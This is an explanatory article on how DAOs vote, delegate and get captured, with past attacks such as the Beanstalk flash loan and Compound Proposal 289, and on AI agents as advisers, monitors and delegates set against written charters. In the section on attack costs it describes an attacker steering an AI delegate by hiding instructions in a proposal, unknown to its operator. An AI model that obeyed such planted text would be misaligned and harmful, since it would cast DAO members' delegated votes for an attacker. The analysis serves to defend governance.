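# AI Delegates and Written Charters in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations

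## DAOs, delegates and AI agents that vote

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members control shared funds or software by vote, with a blockchain recording the votes or carrying out their results. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. Many of the largest DAOs govern financial services that run on blockchains, such as exchanges and lending markets. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) puts the treasuries of major DAOs at more than $8 billion.

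Many DAOs also have a charter, a written statement of their rules and purposes, which may be called a constitution, an Atlas or bylaws. Since 2024, some DAOs have let AI agents advise on proposals, watch for dangerous ones, or vote. An AI agent here is a program that is built around a language model and can take actions as well as write text. Its influence depends on where it enters the voting procedure.

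### From forum post to execution

A DAO's voting procedure is usually coded in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run as written once someone calls them. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) lists three basic components of a DAO: smart contracts, a treasury that they manage, and a governance token. Each token is tradable and normally carries one vote, so anyone who buys more tokens gets more votes.

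The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* describes a proposal's complete path through one DAO. Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions on top of Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Its DAO sorts proposals into two classes. "Constitutional" proposals change the text or procedures of its constitution, install or modify the network's software, or use the special permissions of a chain's owner. Everything else, such as a request for a grant, is "non-Constitutional".

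A member who wants a software upgrade can first post a draft on the DAO's forum for at least a week of discussion, then gauge interest with a poll called a temperature check. Both steps are optional. Only an address that represents at least 500,000 votable tokens can open the poll, and a simple majority decides it, with no minimum turnout. If the poll fails, the Foundation encourages the author to stop and voters to reject the proposal if it goes ahead, but the author can still proceed. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the contracts of 48 DAOs with large treasuries and described the same gap at Uniswap, Aave and Gitcoin, where a proposer can skip the poll and go straight to the binding vote.

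To start the binding vote, the member submits the proposal to a smart contract from an address that represents at least 1,000,000 votable tokens. Three days later, the contract takes a snapshot of how voting power is distributed, and voting opens. The upgrade passes if it gets more votes for than against and reaches a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. Arbitrum counts "for" and "abstain" votes toward the quorum, which is 50 percent of delegated tokens for a Constitutional proposal and 40 percent for any other, within fixed upper and lower limits. If the vote reaches its quorum only in the last two days, voting runs two days longer to give opponents time to respond.

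A quorum keeps a handful of holders from passing a measure when few others vote. It can also prevent a DAO from passing anything once its members have stopped voting, but a DAO can lower its quorum. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reported that the DAO behind the Magic Internet Money stablecoin approved its own winding-down on the second attempt, after cutting the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million.

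Once the upgrade has passed, a delay called a timelock gives people who dislike the decision time to withdraw their money before it takes effect. A message then carries the result to Ethereum, where another delay lets pending transactions finish before the contract executes the change.

| Stage on Arbitrum | Constitutional proposal | Other proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chain poll | 7 days | 7 days |
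| Notice before the snapshot | 3 days | 3 days |
| On-chain vote | 14 days, or 16 if extended | 14 days, or 16 if extended |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 days | 3 days |
| Message to Ethereum | about 7 days | none |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 days | none |
| Minimum total, without the forum week | 42 days | 27 days |

Other DAOs move faster. Half of the 48 that Pahari and colleagues studied vote on-chain, with ballots recorded on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 have no delay between passage and execution, and the rest wait one to three days. In nearly all of them, anyone can trigger execution. The contract checks whether a proposal met the coded thresholds, not whether it complies with the charter, so a malicious proposal that meets the thresholds will also run. Some DAOs therefore give a trusted party a veto.

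The other 24 vote off-chain, on a website called Snapshot, where casting a ballot costs nothing. A small group of trusted members, rather than a program, carries out the result and can decline to do so. They usually share a wallet that requires several signatures. If an AI agent votes on Snapshot, people can therefore still block the result before it affects the treasury. If the agent votes on-chain, the result may take effect after only a waiting period, or immediately.

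### Delegation and Sybil attacks

Most token holders will not spend the time needed to read every proposal, and turnout is low. The standard remedy is delegation, in which a holder assigns voting power to a delegate's address but keeps the tokens. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, by Droll, Kaushik and Messias, describes the aim of delegation as moving votes from apathetic holders to representatives with trusted expertise. The smart contract cannot detect whether a person, a firm or a program controls the delegate's address. AI agents can become delegates without any change to the voting software, according to the documentation of Realms, a platform for DAOs on the Solana blockchain.

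The same limitation makes Sybil attacks possible. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants, here by spreading tokens over many wallets. This gains nothing under one token, one vote, because a hundred wallets with 100 tokens each cast the same 10,000 votes as one wallet with 10,000. But it increases the party's votes under quadratic voting, a rule meant to curb large holders, which gives a wallet holding *w* tokens only √*w* votes. The single wallet then has 100 votes, while the hundred small ones have 10 each, or 1,000 together. In general, splitting *w* tokens equally over *n* wallets yields *n*√(*w*/*n*) = √(*nw*) votes, which is √*n* times as many as one wallet would have.

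Transaction fees limit how far an attacker can split tokens across wallets, but splitting still undermines the quadratic rule. Let *a* be the attacker's budget in tokens, *p* the one-time setup cost and *c* the cost of each extra wallet. Bennett and colleagues show that the attacker can get at most about (*a* − *p*)/(2√*c*) votes, which grows linearly with the budget, as under the ordinary rule. Honest holders who keep one wallet still get only the square root of their holdings. On 50 past proposals from five DAOs, optimal splitting would have multiplied an attacker's quadratic votes by between 1,172 and 4,039.

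*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists dangers of letting agents take part in governance, including Sybil attacks, vote manipulation and the concentration of influence in whoever controls the most sophisticated agents. When votes are weighted by tokens alone, a thousand copies of an agent have no more voting power than one copy with the same total number of tokens. Extra copies can still matter where people count participants, such as in a forum debate.

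### What a language model receives when it judges a proposal

A language model takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Apart from what it absorbed in training, it has only its input to go on. For an agent that judges proposals, that input can have four parts:

- standing instructions, which the operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) writes once and reuses for every proposal;
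- the text of the charter;
- the proposal, ideally with the code it would execute;
- retrieved context, meaning material that other software looks up for the case at hand, such as forum comments, earlier votes or market prices.

The operator decides which of these the model gets. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tests a simulated voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and prints its instructions in full. The software gathers the proposal's title, text and options, the votes cast so far, a sentiment score for the forum thread, the outcomes of similar past proposals, and changes in the token's price and in the deposits the DAO's software holds. The model must then choose the one option that "will maximize the organization's long-term growth" and write a justification. The listed inputs do not include a charter. The sample code in the Realms documentation also leaves it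 out, giving the model the proposal's name, description and transactions, plus the DAO's voting settings. A model with these inputs can still judge whether a proposal looks profitable or safe, but it can only guess whether the DAO's rules allow it, based on what it saw in training or what the proposal's author chose to mention.

Context also changes during a vote. Capponi and colleagues compared their agent's choices at the start of voting, without the running tally or ongoing discussion, with its choices at the end. The choices differed on 134 proposals, or 3.97 percent. New information probably explains much of the difference, but language models can also answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

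Such variation is partly deliberate, because software usually draws the next fragment at random according to the computed probabilities. An operator can turn this off by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable fragment. Even then, commercial services do not return identical answers every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the sums. The differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends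 on that choice.

An operator who runs the model on its own machines can remove this effect with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Token holders usually cannot tell from outside whether the operator has done this, so one changed vote on a close question is weak evidence that anybody altered the agent.

### Adviser, monitor and voter

An AI adviser may summarize a proposal, sort it by subject or recommend a vote, but people cast the votes. Voters can still notice its errors if they read more than the recommendation. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, warns that people who trust an agent too much may lose sight of changes in the DAO and the world around it. A bad recommendation also does more harm when it goes to thousands of holders rather than one, because it can move all their votes in the same direction.

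A monitor raises alarms. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that flags proposals whose code departs from their written description. Bennett and colleagues recount an attack that shows the need for such a system. In May 2023, an attacker copied an earlier proposal at Tornado Cash, hid a self-destruct routine in it and drained treasury funds. If a monitor misses a harmful proposal, the waiting period passes unused. If it raises too many false alarms, the people who must check them waste their time and eventually stop checking. Even a correct alarm needs someone able and willing to act on it. Pahari and colleagues mention an attack on Yuan Finance that succeeded although the DAO had a vetoer, who did not cancel the proposal.

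An AI voter holds voting power. On Realms, the operator gives the agent its own wallet, with a little money for fees and no governance tokens, and token owners delegate their voting power to that wallet. The agent's software watches for open proposals, fetches each one's description and transactions, passes them to the model, and signs and submits the vote. If the model misjudges a proposal, the vote has already been cast by the time anyone reads the reasoning. Owners can revoke the delegation at any time, which the Realms documentation treats as the main human override. However, in DAOs that fix voting power at a snapshot, revoking after the snapshot does not affect the vote in progress.

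Agents that vote are still a small part of the field. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains and found 10 that describe agents participating in governance. One agent can also advise, monitor and vote, so a single misreading can lead it to make the wrong recommendation, fail to raise an alarm and cast the wrong vote.

### Whether a proposal is wise and whether the charter permits it

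Any of these agents may have to judge whether a proposal is wise, which depends on costs, risks and what the members want. It may also have to judge whether the charter permits the proposal, a separate question that depends on the charter's words and how they apply to the case.

Suppose a DAO pays programmers to maintain free mapping software, and Article 4 of its charter reads, "The treasury may hold only ether and the DAO's own token." A member proposes exchanging a third of the treasury for short-term government bonds to protect two years of salaries if cryptocurrency prices collapse. Article 4 forbids this, even though it is sensible financial planning and most members might well favor it. The DAO should amend Article 4 before buying the bonds.

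Amending a charter can require more support than passing an ordinary proposal. ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, requires 50 percent approval for an ordinary proposal and two thirds for a constitutional amendment, according to its *Process of submitting a Proposal*. If the mapping DAO had the same thresholds, a bond purchase with 60 percent support would pass as an ordinary proposal and the smart contract would execute it, even though the charter forbids the purchase and the same majority could not amend it. To prevent this, someone would have to read the charter and persuade enough other voters to oppose the purchase.

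Cardano, another blockchain, gives the two questions to different people. Holders of its currency delegate their votes on proposals to representatives. The Cardano website also describes an elected committee of seven that checks proposals against the constitution. According to *Constitutional Committee*, a page from Intersect, an organization that supports Cardano's governance, each committee member has one vote regardless of wealth, and the committee cannot rewrite a proposal once it is up for a vote. Intersect says the committee's review has a "limited scope" and covers only constitutionality.

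Most AI delegates have no such division of labor, so their standing instructions determine whether they judge a proposal on its merits or against the charter. A model told to maximize long-term growth would probably vote for the bonds, while one given the text of Article 4 and told to reject whatever the charter forbids should vote against them, and each vote would be correct under its instructions. A token holder who sees only "against" cannot tell whether the agent applied Article 4 or thought the bonds were a poor investment. An operator can remove that doubt by requiring the agent to record, before it votes, one answer on the proposal's merits and another on whether the charter allows it, citing the article it relied on.

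## Low turnout and the capture of DAO votes

One argument for AI delegates starts from low turnout. Capponi and colleagues, introducing their simulated voter, note that participation in DAO votes frequently falls well below 10 percent of eligible members. Droll and colleagues cite earlier findings that only 1 percent of users vote frequently and that holders exercise only 15 percent of voting power. The first two figures are shares of people, while the third is a share of voting power, which indicates how many tokens an attacker would have to outvote.

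### What turnout figures count

The 15 percent appears to come from *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, by Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022). The paper covers 84 proposals at Compound, a lending service, and 10 at Uniswap, an exchange, from November 2019 to March 2022. On average, less than 10 percent of all tokens were used in a vote. About a third of the tokens were not yet in circulation, so this turnout was 15 percent of circulating tokens. At both DAOs, holders must delegate tokens, to themselves or to someone else, before anyone can vote with them. Holders had delegated only about 20 percent of all Uniswap tokens by the end of the period, so turnout there would have been somewhat under half of delegated tokens.

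Counting voters gives much lower figures. About 20 delegates voted on a typical Compound proposal, which is about 1 percent of the 1,766 delegates and 0.01 percent of the 188,198 addresses that held tokens. Neither percentage counts people exactly, since one person can use many addresses and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' tokens at a single address. A holder who has delegated to an active voter also takes part in a sense, but is not counted among the 20.

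To win a DAO vote, an attacker has to cast more tokens than the opposing voters, regardless of who owns those tokens. Fritsch and colleagues calculate that 7.5 percent of circulating tokens would have been enough to win an average vote. They put participation at US companies' shareholder meetings at about 70 percent.

Many DAOs require holders to register tokens before voting, usually by delegating or locking them, and most tokens are not registered. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs as of September 1, 2025, 36 of which had this requirement. On average, holders in those 36 had registered 21 percent of outstanding tokens, which exclude the DAO's own treasury and tokens that recipients have not yet earned. Only four DAOs had more than half registered. Average turnout in the 36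 DAOs could therefore be at most 21 percent of outstanding tokens, and it is lower in practice because some registered tokens go unvoted.

Many of the missing votes belong to people who keep their tokens where voting is difficult. On average, centralized exchanges such as Binance held more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens. Another 3.5 percent were in decentralized exchanges and lending programs, many of which have no function for registering to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these exchanges and programs held more tokens than holders had registered to vote. If Binance voted with its customers' tokens, turnout would rise, but Binance would also gain power. It registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake.

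*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) reports that holders were actively delegating about 15.7 percent of Cardano's circulating currency in March 2026. Cardano counts approval against active, non-abstaining votes only, so a measure that needs 67 percent from the representatives can get it with the backing of about 10.5 percent of the currency (0.67 × 15.7). Some measures also need the consent of other bodies. A threshold set against all tokens would be safer, but no measure could reach it with participation this low.

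### How few voters can decide

Studies also measure concentration in different ways. *Control of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Appel and Grennan, 2023) and *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examine who controls actual decisions. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) and *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) use the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of delegates or other participants who would form a majority if everyone with voting power used it. The coefficient is usually higher than the number of voters who decide a real proposal, because some large delegates don't vote.

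| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Grennan | 10,639 proposals, 151 DAOs | Often three or fewer entities control most decisions |
| *Blockchain Governance* | Aave, Compound, Lido, Uniswap | In many cases, the top three voters can decide |
| *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* | 21 DAOs | Fewer than 10 participants hold a majority in 17 |
| Fritsch and colleagues | March 2022 | Majority needs 8 delegates at Compound, 11 at Uniswap, 18 at ENS |
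| Messias and Ide | June 2025 | Majority needs 13 delegates at Compound, 16 at Uniswap, 1 at ENS |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs, September 2025 | Top 10 hold more than half of voting power in 39 |

Compound and Uniswap became slightly less concentrated between 2022 and 2025. ENS fell from 18 delegates to one, a drop so large that the two studies may have counted different addresses. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens from its own treasury to register, which could explain the drop, but nobody has established the cause.

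### Delegations that nobody uses

Delegation raises turnout only if the delegate votes. In March 2022, the second-largest delegate at Uniswap held the votes of almost 12.8 million tokens, all delegated by a single address, and had never used them. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) looks at DAOs that delegate to one another and finds that only 16 of 38 such delegates had ever voted. On Cardano, 551 of 1,544 registered representatives were active in March 2026.

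Token holders seldom change their representatives. Talmon and Elem tracked 220,784 Cardano delegators from September 2024 to August 2025 and found that 94 percent never switched, although switching is free and takes effect within days. Some were presumably satisfied, but others stayed with a representative who had become inactive or whose views had diverged from theirs, which Talmon and Elem attribute to inertia. An AI delegate would solve the inactivity problem, since software can vote every time. But if holders monitor it as little as they monitor human representatives, it will keep their votes even after its operator replaces the model or rewrites its instructions.

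### Borrowed tokens: Beanstalk

Low turnout makes it cheaper to capture a DAO, meaning to control its decisions against the other members' interests. In a separate study of voting rules, Pahari and colleagues reviewed 28 attacks from an earlier survey and classed 10 as token acquisitions, in which an attacker gathers enough voting power to pass a harmful proposal. Five of the 10 failed, all in DAOs where a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it.

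An attacker can borrow the assets needed to win a vote instead of buying tokens. In April 2022, someone used flash loans to take control of Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin. A flash loan needs no collateral because the whole blockchain transaction is cancelled unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The day before, the attacker had submitted a proposal to pay out the project's funds. In one transaction, the attacker borrowed assets, deposited them in exchange for votes, reached the two-thirds majority that Beanstalk required for emergency measures, executed the proposal and repaid the loans. Because all of this happened in a single transaction, nobody could intervene after the votes appeared and before the money was gone.

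A snapshot taken before voting opens prevents this, because tokens borrowed and returned within one transaction do not show up in it. The snapshot does not stop an attacker who borrows tokens for days or weeks.

### Accumulated tokens: Compound

Pahari and colleagues identified 29 wallets that the buyers behind Compound's Proposal 289 used to gather large amounts of the governance token in the four months before the July 2024 vote. The wallets received about 560,000 tokens through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound itself. Forum members suspected that the group had about 325,000, less than half of the actual total.

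Proposal 289 was the group's third attempt to pass such a measure. The first two failed, but opposing votes fell with each attempt, probably because members expected another defeat. Proposal 289 had only about 119,000 votes in favor until the last 34 minutes, when another 563,591 arrived, the last of them eight minutes before the close. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 682,191 in favor, less than 7 percent of Compound's 10 million tokens. The group later agreed to cancel the proposal, and Compound appointed a vetoer.

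Higher turnout would have defeated Proposal 289. Pahari and colleagues believe that the attack would probably also have failed if Compound had extended the vote when its quorum was reached late, or had accepted only votes against the proposal at the end. In their sample, 44 of the 48 DAOs had no protection against last-minute voting. Seven, including Uniswap, had all three of the weaknesses that the buyers exploited at Compound: votes that could be used instantly, no defense against late voting, and nobody who could stop a harmful proposal.

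As another defense, some DAOs require voters to lock their tokens for weeks or years, so anyone who damages the DAO also damages an asset they cannot sell. Among the 48 DAOs, none with this rule had suffered a token acquisition attack, according to Pahari and colleagues. But holders who dislike long locks hand their tokens to intermediaries, which then get the votes. One such intermediary, Convex, controls 53 percent of the voting power at Curve, another exchange.

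### Code that did more than its text said: Tornado Cash

Honest members approved the Tornado Cash attacker's copied proposal, so the attacker did not need to gather votes. After the vote, the attacker used a hidden self-destruct routine to delete the proposal's code and put different code at the same address. The DAO's contract then ran the replacement, which gave the attacker enough false votes to control all later decisions.

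More voters would have helped only if some of them had read the code and understood what it could do. An AI delegate that relied on the written description without checking it against the code would probably have voted with the majority.

### Bought votes: LobbyFi in Arbitrum

LobbyFi is a marketplace where token holders delegate their votes and receive a share of what buyers pay for them. In April 2025, a user paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to use 19.3 million votes in an election to Arbitrum's oversight and transparency committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth more than $6.5 million, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, so the buyer paid about 0.15 percent of the tokens' price to control their votes for one decision. This gave the buyer more votes than well-known delegates such as Wintermute and L2Beat. The purchased votes equaled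 about 6 percent of the 320 million delegated in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*.

There is no good evidence that these votes decided the election. One delegate in the Arbitrum forum thread *DAO Discussion* treats a victory through bought votes as hypothetical. The delegate expects LobbyFi to matter more in elections with many candidates, where 20 million votes for one of them can change the ranking, than in yes-or-no votes on proposals. Another participant in the thread argues that because the sale was public, other delegates could respond by moving their votes to rival candidates.

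A security firm later repeated the experiment on a more important body. blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, describes paying 1.4 ether for LobbyFi votes in the election of Arbitrum's Security Council. Emergency changes to the network require signatures from nine of the council's 12 members, so four hostile members could block an emergency repair. The firm announced its purchase and promised to resign if elected. Delegates who had held votes back then used them to keep the firm from winning a seat. Entropy, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, accused the firm of endangering the network's reputation to create a spectacle. The firm estimates that a guaranteed seat would have required about 30 million tokens, worth about $8.5 million, and considers the steady decline in delegation the underlying problem.

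Both purchases were public. *Liquefaction* (2024) presents software for buying votes without other members seeing that a sale took place. The software pays holders automatically and prevents them from overriding the purchased vote. The response that worked in the Security Council election would not be possible against a buyer who used this software.

### What an AI delegate adds to the cost of an attack

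Suppose a DAO votes on a proposal to send its treasury to an attacker. Members cast 60 million votes against it, only the attacker votes in favor, and the quorum is low enough not to matter. The attacker needs just over 60 million votes to win. Owners of another 50 million tokens, who never vote, now delegate them to an AI agent.

| What the AI delegate does | Votes the attacker must supply |
|---|---|
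| Abstains | just over 60 million |
| Votes against | just over 110 million |
| Votes in favor, because the attacker has steered it | just over 10 million |

An attacker who steers the agent needs 100 million fewer votes to win, twice what the agent holds, because 50 million votes move from one side to the other. On Arbitrum and other DAOs that count votes in favor toward the quorum, the steered votes would also help the attacker reach the quorum.

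The same reasoning gives a minimum for what steering the agent must cost. Let *A* be the votes that members cast against the proposal, *I* the votes held by the agent, *c* the price of one vote and *S* the cost of steering the agent. Without the agent, the attack costs *cA*. With it, the attacker can either outvote the agent for *c*(*A* + *I*) or steer it and buy the remaining votes for *c*(*A* − *I*) + *S*, whichever is cheaper. The second plan costs more than *cA* only if *S* is greater than *cI*, so the agent makes the DAO safer only if steering it costs more than buying as many votes as it holds.

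That minimum can be low where people can rent votes. At the price of the first LobbyFi purchase, 50 million votes would cost about $26,000, although a buyer would probably have to pay more per vote for so many. If someone could steer the agent for less than it would cost to rent those votes, the DAO would be easier to capture than if the 50 million tokens had stayed idle.

Higher turnout therefore protects a DAO only if the added votes, whether cast by people or by AI delegates, are hard to steer. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, warns that bribing a few delegates can be enough to capture a vote where they hold most of the voting power, but adds that many delegates are publicly known, which deters them from selling their votes. A bribed delegate has agreed to the bargain and can be held responsible. But an attacker who hides instructions in a proposal can steer an AI delegate without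 its operator's agreement, and the operator may not know it has happened.

When voters do judge for themselves, extra participation can save a treasury. Indexed Finance nearly lost money to an attacker's proposal because few members were paying attention. Pahari and colleagues report that a prominent member raised the alarm and many others voted against the proposal at the last minute.

### Abstention without capture

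Not voting can be a reasonable choice, because reading a technical proposal takes time, an on-chain vote costs a fee, and a small holder will almost never change the result. In most DAOs members can also see the running tally, so someone whose side is well ahead has little reason to pay the fee. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites research in which turnout fell as transaction fees rose. Pahari and colleagues found that more addresses take part in Uniswap's free off-chain polls than in its binding on-chain votes, but that the on-chain votes involve far more tokens. Many of the people who drop out are therefore small holders, for whom the fee is large compared with their influence.

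Those who remain may also want much the same things as those who leave. Fritsch and colleagues compared the largest delegates, who together held 90 percent of voting power, with all the others. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and 1 of 10 Uniswap proposals. This weakens the claim that a few large voters routinely override everyone else. But small delegates may sometimes copy large ones, and proposals that large delegates oppose may never reach a vote. The comparison also leaves out holders who did not delegate.

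The people who built a DAO can hold much of its voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* describes an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that project owners, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide proposals alone in 7.54 percent of them. That may be unsurprising in a young project. The same review covers research on trading around proposals that gives stronger evidence of a conflict of interest. People who managed proposals earned 9.5 percent more than the market, while other voters made no significant gain. These profits suggest that some insiders use their position to benefit themselves, though they do not show that the proposals harmed the DAO.

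Turnout figures can show how cheaply someone could capture a DAO, but showing that someone did also requires evidence of what the winners did and who lost as a result. A vote in which 5 percent of tokens approve a routine software update may have the same turnout as a captured vote. At Compound, the evidence beyond turnout includes the 29 wallets, the underestimated holdings and the votes cast in the final half hour.

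## Written charters and where they are ambiguous

The smart contracts at Beanstalk and Compound counted the attackers' votes correctly, so members who object to what those votes approved must base their objection on something else. They usually rely on an idea of what the treasury is for, and a charter puts such ideas in writing.

A charter can give the treasury a purpose. Under Article III of the ENS constitution, income goes first to keeping the naming system viable and improving it, and only money that ENS does not reasonably need for this may go to other public goods. A charter can also limit what a majority may do, as Article I does by barring ENS from taking away names that people own. It can set procedures, such as Arbitrum's sequence of polls, votes and delays, and it can name someone to interpret it.

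| Charter | Who decides what it means | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Sky's Atlas | Officials called Facilitators, though token holders can change the text | Voting rules, but not the purposes in the text |
| Arbitrum constitution | The author who classes a proposal, then the delegates who vote on it | Quorums, delays and the permissions of each voting contract |
| ENS constitution | Token holders, by voting | The DAO's inability to seize a registered name |
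| Cardano constitution | An elected committee of seven | Numerical limits on many network settings |

### How much of a charter software can check

Software can enforce a rule only if a programmer can write it as a test on data the software can read. Cardano has done this for part of its charter, the 2025 constitution. An appendix contains "guardrails", many of which are limits on the network's settings. For example, the fee per byte of a transaction must be between 30 and 1,000 lovelace (a lovelace is a millionth of one unit of Cardano's currency). A program called the guardrails script tests every proposal to change such settings or withdraw treasury money, and the network rejects any that fail before they reach a vote.

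The appendix also marks which guardrails the script cannot check. One requires anyone changing the fees to consider whether lower fees would make it cheaper to flood the network with junk transactions. A program cannot check whether someone has considered this properly, so the constitutional committee has to judge.

The committee needs two thirds of its votes to approve a proposal. If all seven members vote, five must find the proposal constitutional, so three can block it. A member who votes against must cite the article or guardrail at issue, but three members can block a proposal even if their objections differ. The committee has no vote on motions to remove or replace its own members.

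ENS has no such committee. Its token holders use a single vote to decide both whether the constitution allows a proposal and whether they want it. The contract that records .eth names protects part of Article I, because it gives the DAO no way to take a name from its owner before the registration expires. The article also forbids unfair discrimination between owners, for instance in the price of renewals, but the DAO can install new pricing software, and no code checks whether the new prices are fair.

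At Arbitrum, a proposal's author makes the first interpretive decision by classifying it as Constitutional or non-Constitutional, which determines the quorum. With 320 million tokens delegated, as in March 2025, a Constitutional proposal would need 160 million votes and a non-Constitutional one 128 million, leaving aside the fixed limits. A proposal with 140 million votes in favor or abstaining would reach quorum only if it were classified as non-Constitutional.

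Software catches some wrong classifications. Arbitrum has a separate voting contract for each class, and the one for non-Constitutional proposals lacks the permissions needed to upgrade the network. But suppose a member proposes paying a new committee to review drafts before they go to a vote. If authors may ignore the reviews, the proposal only spends money. If authors need the committee's approval, the proposal changes the constitution's procedures and belongs in the Constitutional class. The payment submitted to the contract is the same either way, so delegates have to read the proposal and object if its author chose the wrong class.

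### The Atlas, past and present

The Atlas is much more detailed than the other three charters. It belongs to Sky, the issuer of the stablecoins Dai and USDS, which was called MakerDAO until 2024. *Maker Atlas Immutable Alignment Artifact* (rune, 2023) set out the original version, which token holders ratified in March 2023 and later amended. "rune" is the forum handle of Rune Christensen, a co-founder of MakerDAO. The original sat above separate rulebooks, called Scopes, for subjects such as governance and financial stability. Sky has since merged the original and the Scopes into a single tree of documents, known during the changeover as Atlas v2.

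| Subject | Original Atlas (historical) | Current Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and spirit of a rule | Defined | Same definition, lightly reworded |
| Small misaligned acts | Warning against them | Same warning |
| Misalignment | Must be possible to prove | Definition does not mention proof |
| Conflicts between documents | Two contradictory rules | The Atlas prevails over the rulebooks of Sky's business units |
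| Interpreters | Facilitators | Facilitators, under a new structure |
| Minimum support for a weekly edit | 20,000 MKR | 480 million SKY |

The two minimums represent the same voting power because Sky replaced its old governance token, MKR, at 24,000 SKY per MKR.

In the Atlas's definitions, someone who reads by the "letter of the rule" follows the exact wording and often exploits a loophole. Someone who reads by the "spirit of the rule" looks for the rule's purpose "while remaining bound by the letter of the rule". If the wording is faulty, the reader must use a method the organization has already established for disabling or replacing the rule. Someone who cites a clause's purpose to justify ignoring it is therefore not following its spirit in the Atlas's sense. In the earlier example of the mapping DAO, a member might argue that Article 4 exists to keep the treasury safe and that government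 bonds are safer than ether, but would still have to oppose the purchase until the DAO had amended the article.

The Atlas illustrates the distinction with an easier case. A company finds a pollutant that is as harmful as the gases covered by environmental regulations but is not covered itself, and profits by emitting it. A competitor that respects the spirit of the regulations declines to emit the pollutant and asks the government to close the loophole. The competitor does not have to choose between the letter and the spirit of the regulations, because declining complies with both.

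People can also disagree about the spirit of a charter. The Atlas assumes that every rule aims to serve human values and the public good, an ideal it calls "Universal Alignment", and Sky's official delegates must use their votes to uphold it. Both versions state that this ideal can't be measured deterministically and will always be open to debate. In the original, rune wrote that a truly objective reading was impossible, and therefore required each official voter committee to have its own strategic bias. The committees were supposed to counterbalance one another and arrive somewhere near the ideal.

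The Atlas uses the term "Slippery Slope Misalignment" for small departures from a rule's purpose that people excuse because each one is minor, well meant or useful. It lists a governance attack and financial collapse as possible results. In a related problem, "incentive slack", nobody enforces a rule, or the rule is so impractical that people routinely bypass it, and others then expect to get away with breaking rules generally. The same problem can arise through interpretive drift, in which a rule's wording stays fixed but its application shifts.

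In practice, MakerDAO treated some breaches as less serious than others. The original Atlas called any misalignment "always very serious" but allowed a warning for a mild first breach. *MIP113*, the old rulebook for the Governance Scope, lists five delegates who lost their official status and two committee members who received formal warnings.

The change in the definition of misalignment could affect such cases. Under the original wording, misalignment existed only when it was "possible to prove" that someone lacked Universal Alignment or acted against it, so an accused delegate could have argued that the evidence was too weak. The current definition alone does not provide that defense, although procedural rules elsewhere in the Atlas may still require evidence.

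### Who interprets the Atlas, and how often it changes

Facilitators handle the everyday interpretation. rune wanted them to "think for themselves" as little as possible, follow the text and justify their decisions with public information. MIP113 added a formal procedure for questions about the Atlas:

- Any participant could request an interpretation, and the Facilitators had to respond if an official delegate or committee member supported the request.
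- They had 30 days, or 45 if they published a reason for the delay.
- They had to publish their reasoning and how each of them had voted. If they could not reach a majority, token holders voted.
- Their interpretation went on record as a precedent, and anyone who saw it doing harm could ask for a review.

The original Atlas called for MIP113 and its companion documents to be deleted when Atlas v2 took effect, so this procedure probably no longer applies. Facilitators still interpret the current Atlas. The most powerful, the Core Facilitator, does so on behalf of a body in the Core Council, which enforces the Atlas and handles governance disputes.

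Token holders can change the text every week. Each three-day poll opens on a Monday and covers a package of edits that a delegate has submitted. The package passes if yes votes outnumber no votes and reach 480 million SKY. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (May 11, 2026) combined nine edits, which ranged from capitalizing the word "Spell" (Sky's name for the smart contract that carries out a vote) to a process for shutting down business units. The June 22 package had 12 edits. It would have changed who can override the Atlas, and it included two grants totaling 1.5 million USDS. Voters could only accept or reject each package whole, so they could not approve the grants without also approving the new override powers.

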